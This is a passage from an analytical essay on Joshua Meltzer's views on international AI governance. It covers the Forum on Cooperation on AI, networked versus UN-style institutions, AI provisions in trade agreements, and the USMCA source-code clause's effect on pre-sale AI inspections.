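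The Forum's attendance is better documented than its influence. Hundreds of people took part in the first nine dialogues, and senior officials were still coming in 2026, which shows that governments found the meetings worth their time. Proving influence would take more, such as a government paper that credits the Forum or a draft law that officials rewrote after a dialogue, and no such evidence has turned up. Participants reviewed progress on the recommendations in December 2022, but the published entry does not include their findings. The Chatham House rule may hide some influence, because officials who used an idea from a dialogue could not say whose it was.

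The Forum probably helped officials understand one another's plans, which was one of its stated aims. This could be fairly tested by asking the officials who wrote AI policy in the seven governments what they learned there and whether they used it.

### The governments outside the room

The Forum's membership leaves out China and almost all developing countries. The 2021 report defended the choice by citing the seven governments' shared democratic values and their trade and security ties. Their economies together produced almost half of the world's output. A small group with similar political systems can also talk more candidly and agree more quickly.

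But its agreements may not suit anyone else. Before the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, it asked governments and other groups about their priorities. Governments' top priority was building countries' capacity to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. The meeting was open to all 193 member states, many of which have few AI companies to regulate and are more concerned with getting access to the technology.

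The Forum has tried to make up for this through its agenda. A dialogue in December 2021 dealt with China and led to the Brookings Institution paper *Can democracies cooperate with China on AI research?* The paper notes that China and the United States were each other's largest partners in AI research, and that China was also a major partner of the Forum's other six members. It recommends judging joint research by its risks and benefits, and opposes a complete break in most cases. In February 2024 participants discussed African countries' AI strategies and how to include the Global South, and a year later they discussed Latin America.

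These meetings gave the members more information about other countries but did not give those countries a permanent seat. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Participants in that month's Forum dialogue noted that the organization had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it offered few clear commitments. Several also worried that the Chinese organization and Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with technology supply chains, would push countries towards one camp or the other.

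## His views on how AI should be governed across borders

Meltzer has argued that many existing bodies should share the work of governing AI internationally, and that trade agreements should be used for part of it. He and Cameron Kerry made both arguments in *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence*, a February 2021 Brookings paper written as advice to the new Biden administration.

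Meltzer and Kerry thought American leadership in AI was threatened by China's state-backed industry and by regulation elsewhere that might stifle innovation or discriminate against American companies. They found drawbacks in every forum where governments might respond. The G20 included China and Russia, the G7 gave Europe more weight than its technology justified, and the OECD did not bring heads of government together. They advised the United States to "play the field" and take each issue to the countries most willing to act on it. They also wanted it to use trade agreements more to set rules for AI.

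### A network of existing bodies

Kerry, Meltzer, Andrea Renda and Andrew Wyckoff made the fullest case for networked governance in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025). They argued that because AI's progress is hard to predict, governments need rules they can revise quickly and constant help from people who understand the technology. Even developers, for example, did not foresee how well language models would write computer code.

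Different problems also need different participants. Limits on military AI depend first on the United States and China, while poorer countries' access to AI depends on development banks, companies and aid donors. A single agency would have to handle all of this, and a political dispute could delay all of its work. In a network, the OECD can keep working when the G7 can't agree. Kerry and colleagues even saw some benefit in duplication, because governments can try several approaches and keep the ones that work.

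Their best example is the G7's work on AI, which almost certainly took less time than a treaty would have. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI developers. The G7 based a code of conduct on them and published it on 30 October as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. Another 49 governments then backed the process, and the OECD developed a system for companies to report on how they apply the code.

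Meltzer (2023) was more guarded in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, which he wrote alone. He called the spread of work across many bodies "potentially a feature rather than a bug", but said it excluded some governments, duplicated effort and let progress in one forum go unused in another.

### The case for a central agency

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three founders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, have called for a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Supporters argue that if each country sets its own rules, a developer can work wherever they are weakest, and a dangerous model released there can do harm everywhere. A treaty could bind every member to the same minimum rules, give inspectors a right of access and give small countries a vote. The NYU Center on International Cooperation,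 in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), adds that uncoordinated rules increase uncertainty and erode trust. It wants the UN to bring existing efforts together under a common roadmap.

In *Should the UN govern global AI?*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024) argued that bodies like the IAEA took decades and several treaties to build. They considered the UN essential because it can bring together more countries than any other organization, but they did not think a single governing body should be the goal for the foreseeable future. The IAEA's history is a little more encouraging than they suggest, since President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953 and the IAEA was established in July 1957. Its inspection system took far longer to develop, so an AI agency might also start with modest powers and gain stronger ones later.

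Even some supporters of a UN role want it to be limited. United Nations University's *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) recommends that the UN focus on building consensus, because it has little capacity for technical oversight.

Both approaches now have a record:

| Body | Speed | Coverage | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | Published a code within months of starting in 2023 | G7 and 49 other governments, without China | None; companies choose whether to follow the code and report |
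| Network of AI safety institutes | Formed in November 2024, a year after the first AI safety summit | A small group of mostly rich countries, without China | None of its own; testing depends on national arrangements |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Agreed in principle in September 2024; first report and meeting in July 2026 | Dialogue open to all 193 member states | None; the panel makes no policy recommendations |

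The network has been faster than the UN, which has included more countries. Tanner and colleagues report that several participants in the Forum's July 2026 discussion saw the UN meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. In his 2023 paper, Meltzer called China's involvement clearly important but left how to achieve it outside the paper's scope.

None of the three bodies can compel developers to act. Their political support is also fragile. Fuelle and Lang (2025), in *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, asked whether governments set on winning an AI race would still want to work together on testing. The Hiroshima reporting system was updated in May 2026, but G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted the next month. American testers have voluntary agreements to examine models from several leading developers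 before release. Forum participants wanted independent evaluation to extend beyond the safety institutes.

The UN's position is no more secure, since its Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, governments could later begin negotiating a legal agreement on AI or shut down the UN's work on it.

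Networks are a good way to agree on definitions and test methods, but a poor way to enforce restraint when a country or company can profit by staying out. Kerry and colleagues took the internet as their model, since a loose group of organizations maintains its technical standards without a central authority. Companies have good reason to follow those standards because ignoring them would cut them off from everyone else. But a company that skips an expensive safety test may gain an advantage over its competitors.

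A treaty would face the same conflict of interests, because the United States and China would both have to accept outside inspections of a technology they consider vital to their security. Carnegie Endowment (2024) also considered some fragmentation inevitable because American, European and Chinese approaches to digital policy differ. These are good reasons to doubt that a powerful agency will exist soon, but they do not show that a network could do its job.

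### AI rules in trade agreements

Meltzer's 2023 paper gives trade agreements a larger role. Forums such as the G7 would develop and test ideas, and governments would then write the successful ones into trade agreements as commitments.

Suppose a company in Singapore sells hospitals in Australia and Europe software that reads chest X-rays. It may have to pay for separate tests under each set of rules. Meltzer proposed that governments base their rules on the same international standards where they could. They would also sign mutual recognition agreements, so that a laboratory in Singapore could test the software against European rules and European regulators would accept the result. He wanted similar recognition for audits, which check how a developer manages risk as well as how its product performs. Commitments on data flows and cloud services would make it easier for hospitals to send scans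 to the company's servers.

This approach would spare many governments from creating a new institution, because they already have trade agreements with regular meetings and procedures for settling disputes. Tech Policy Press' *Why Free Trade Agreements Are the Best Bet* makes a similar case, arguing that a global AI treaty is unlikely and that neither the WTO nor any UN agency can govern AI across borders alone.

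Common standards will be hardest to achieve where countries want standards for different purposes. Meltzer recognized that the EU needs standards that protect fundamental rights, while international risk-management standards mostly help an organization meet its own objectives. He would let governments depart from an international standard if they explained why and gave outsiders a chance to comment.

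He also suggested borrowing from the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. Under that agreement, each government decides how much risk to accept, but it must base its rules on a risk assessment and restrict trade no more than necessary. An AI version could expose protectionism disguised as safety, but it could also make it harder to act against a danger nobody has yet measured. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef because the EU had not based it on an adequate risk assessment.

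The food agreement allows provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient, and an AI agreement would need a similar rule. The UN's scientific panel warned in 2026 that by the time the evidence on an AI risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

Meltzer's most demanding proposal was to use trade agreements to make parts of the G7 code binding, including its provisions on sharing information and disclosing risk-management policies. A government might then complain that its partner had failed to make developers disclose enough, whereas trade disputes usually arise because a government has regulated too much. Such complaints are possible, since the USMCA already lets governments challenge violations of workers' rights at individual factories.

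Governments have been slow to take up such ideas. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, commits them only to "endeavor" to promote ethical AI frameworks. Kerry and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that trade agreements had so far done little about AI. Progress has been modest even on older digital questions. The WTO e-commerce agreement, which 67 members signed in March 2026, still lacks strong data rules, according to ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago*.

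Binding commitments may also add little more to trade than non-binding ones. ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, found that binding AI-related provisions were associated with about 13% more trade in sectors that use AI heavily, compared with about 12% for non-binding provisions. Countries that already trade a lot may be more likely to sign such agreements, so neither figure shows how much trade the provisions caused. The results don't cover safety, which may need binding rules even if trade does not.

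### Source code and inspections before sale

Source-code clauses in trade agreements can hinder AI regulation. Companies fear that a government could demand their source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition of entering its market and then pass it to a local competitor. Article 19.16 of the USMCA bars each government from requiring access to source code owned by a person or company from another member country as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code. The digital trade chapter does not apply to government purchasing.

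The article has an exception that allows a regulator or court to require a company to make its code available to the regulator for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorized disclosure.

Suppose Canada requires all AI hiring software to pass a government code inspection before sale, and an American company objects. The ban clearly applies, because the company cannot sell its product without showing the government its code. Canada would argue that each review is a specific inspection of a particular product. The United States could answer that "specific" excludes routine checks of every product and means the government needs a reason to inspect this particular one. Both readings are plausible, and no USMCA panel has ruled on this.

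Canada would be in a weaker position if it sent the code to private auditors, because the exception covers disclosure to "the regulatory body". It would be in a much stronger position if it tested the software without asking for the code, for instance by submitting thousands of invented job applications and comparing the results for men and women. However, Irion (2022), a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, questions whether source-code clauses let governments require the technical access that such tests may need.

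An AI model's behaviour depends heavily on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, but Article 19.16 does not mention them. A regulator could therefore argue that it may demand the weights even where it cannot demand the code. Technology lobbyists want to close this gap, according to a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky sent to the US trade representative on 22 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026).

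Warren and Schakowsky want the clause removed. They wrote that it prevents governments from requiring companies to hand over code unless an investigation is open, which makes it harder to regulate companies before harm occurs. Jayapal (2025), a Democratic member of Congress, objected that it also undermines laws that give customers the right to repair their products. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *Tech Firms Seek to Hijack Biden's Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF) Negotiations*, Daniel Rangel argued that governments need the power to require reviews before release in case companies break their voluntary promises.

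Warren and Schakowsky overstate how much the clause forbids. The exception lists inspections and examinations as well as investigations, and the ban does not protect an American company's code from American regulators. But the critics are right that a legislature cannot be sure a routine pre-sale inspection would survive a challenge. *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2024) finds similar problems for Britain, especially where private bodies carry out the audits. It recommends revising the clauses, or removing them and protecting developers through rules on trade secrets.

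Defenders point to the exceptions. AEI's *No, Debates over Artificial Intelligence Regulation Do Not Preclude Digital Trade Rules* describes a clear exception for legitimate public policy in the USMCA's digital rules, but that wording appears in the article on data flows, not the one on source code. A government could also use the agreement's general exceptions, but Gottwald (2024), testifying for the AFL-CIO labour federation, said panels have read this type of exception narrowly. The defenders' better argument is that Article 19.16 itself permits inspections and examinations while protecting companies from governments that want to take their technology.

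Meltzer addressed the clause briefly in 2023. He wrote that control over source code is a major source of value and can determine who controls an AI model. He considered the ban balanced by the regulator's right to demand code for a specific purpose. He did not say whether that right covers routine inspections before sale.

In the same paper he recommended testing high-risk systems before sale and having outside auditors examine foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. An audit that needs source code could conflict with the clause, especially if a private firm carries it out. He did not discuss this problem, which negotiators could solve by extending the exception to accredited auditors. Google's philanthropic arm and IBM helped fund the Brookings program that published the paper, and both companies have an interest in keeping their code secret.

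There is some evidence that source-code clauses affect laws without any formal dispute. Irion obtained internal European Commission documents through a freedom-of-information request. According to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, they show that a digital trade agreement led the EU to narrow access to source code in its planned AI rules, for both public authorities and outside auditors. The agreement was not the USMCA, and the narrower rules may still allow adequate oversight. But the case supports the critics' worry that officials will weaken a proposal to avoid a trade dispute.

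The three governments could settle the matter at the annual USMCA reviews. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* lists a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible change. Such a letter could confirm that regulators may inspect AI systems before sale, or extend the ban to weights.

### Severe risks from advanced AI

Meltzer has written little about the most severe risks. His 2023 paper covers discrimination, privacy, false information, crime and dangerous instructions, such as how to build a bomb. It leaves out AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which he associated particularly with superhuman AI. It also leaves out national-security uses and related cybersecurity problems. Meltzer said that other forums were discussing these risks and that the G7 and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council might not be the right places to address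 them.

In their 2025 paper, Meltzer, Kerry, Renda and Wyckoff warned that AI that predicts protein structures can help find new drugs but could also help someone develop biological weapons. They thought such dual uses would bring national security into AI governance and make broad international agreement harder. They mentioned existential risk only in passing, saying that some people in countries with AI fear the technology poses such a risk, while the view in most countries with little AI is that the existential risk is going without it.

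He mainly proposes compatible rules, testing and disclosure. None of the four papers discussed here calls for a cap on computing power used in training, a licence to build advanced models or a pause in development. In 2023 he cited an open letter calling for a pause as a sign of growing anxiety, without saying whether he agreed. The "redlines" in the Forum's 2021 report concern unacceptable uses of AI.

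These papers therefore leave open how likely Meltzer thinks a catastrophe is and whether he would support limits on AI development. Agreed tests for dangerous capabilities could help governments enforce such limits, but governments would still have to decide what to do when a model fails one.
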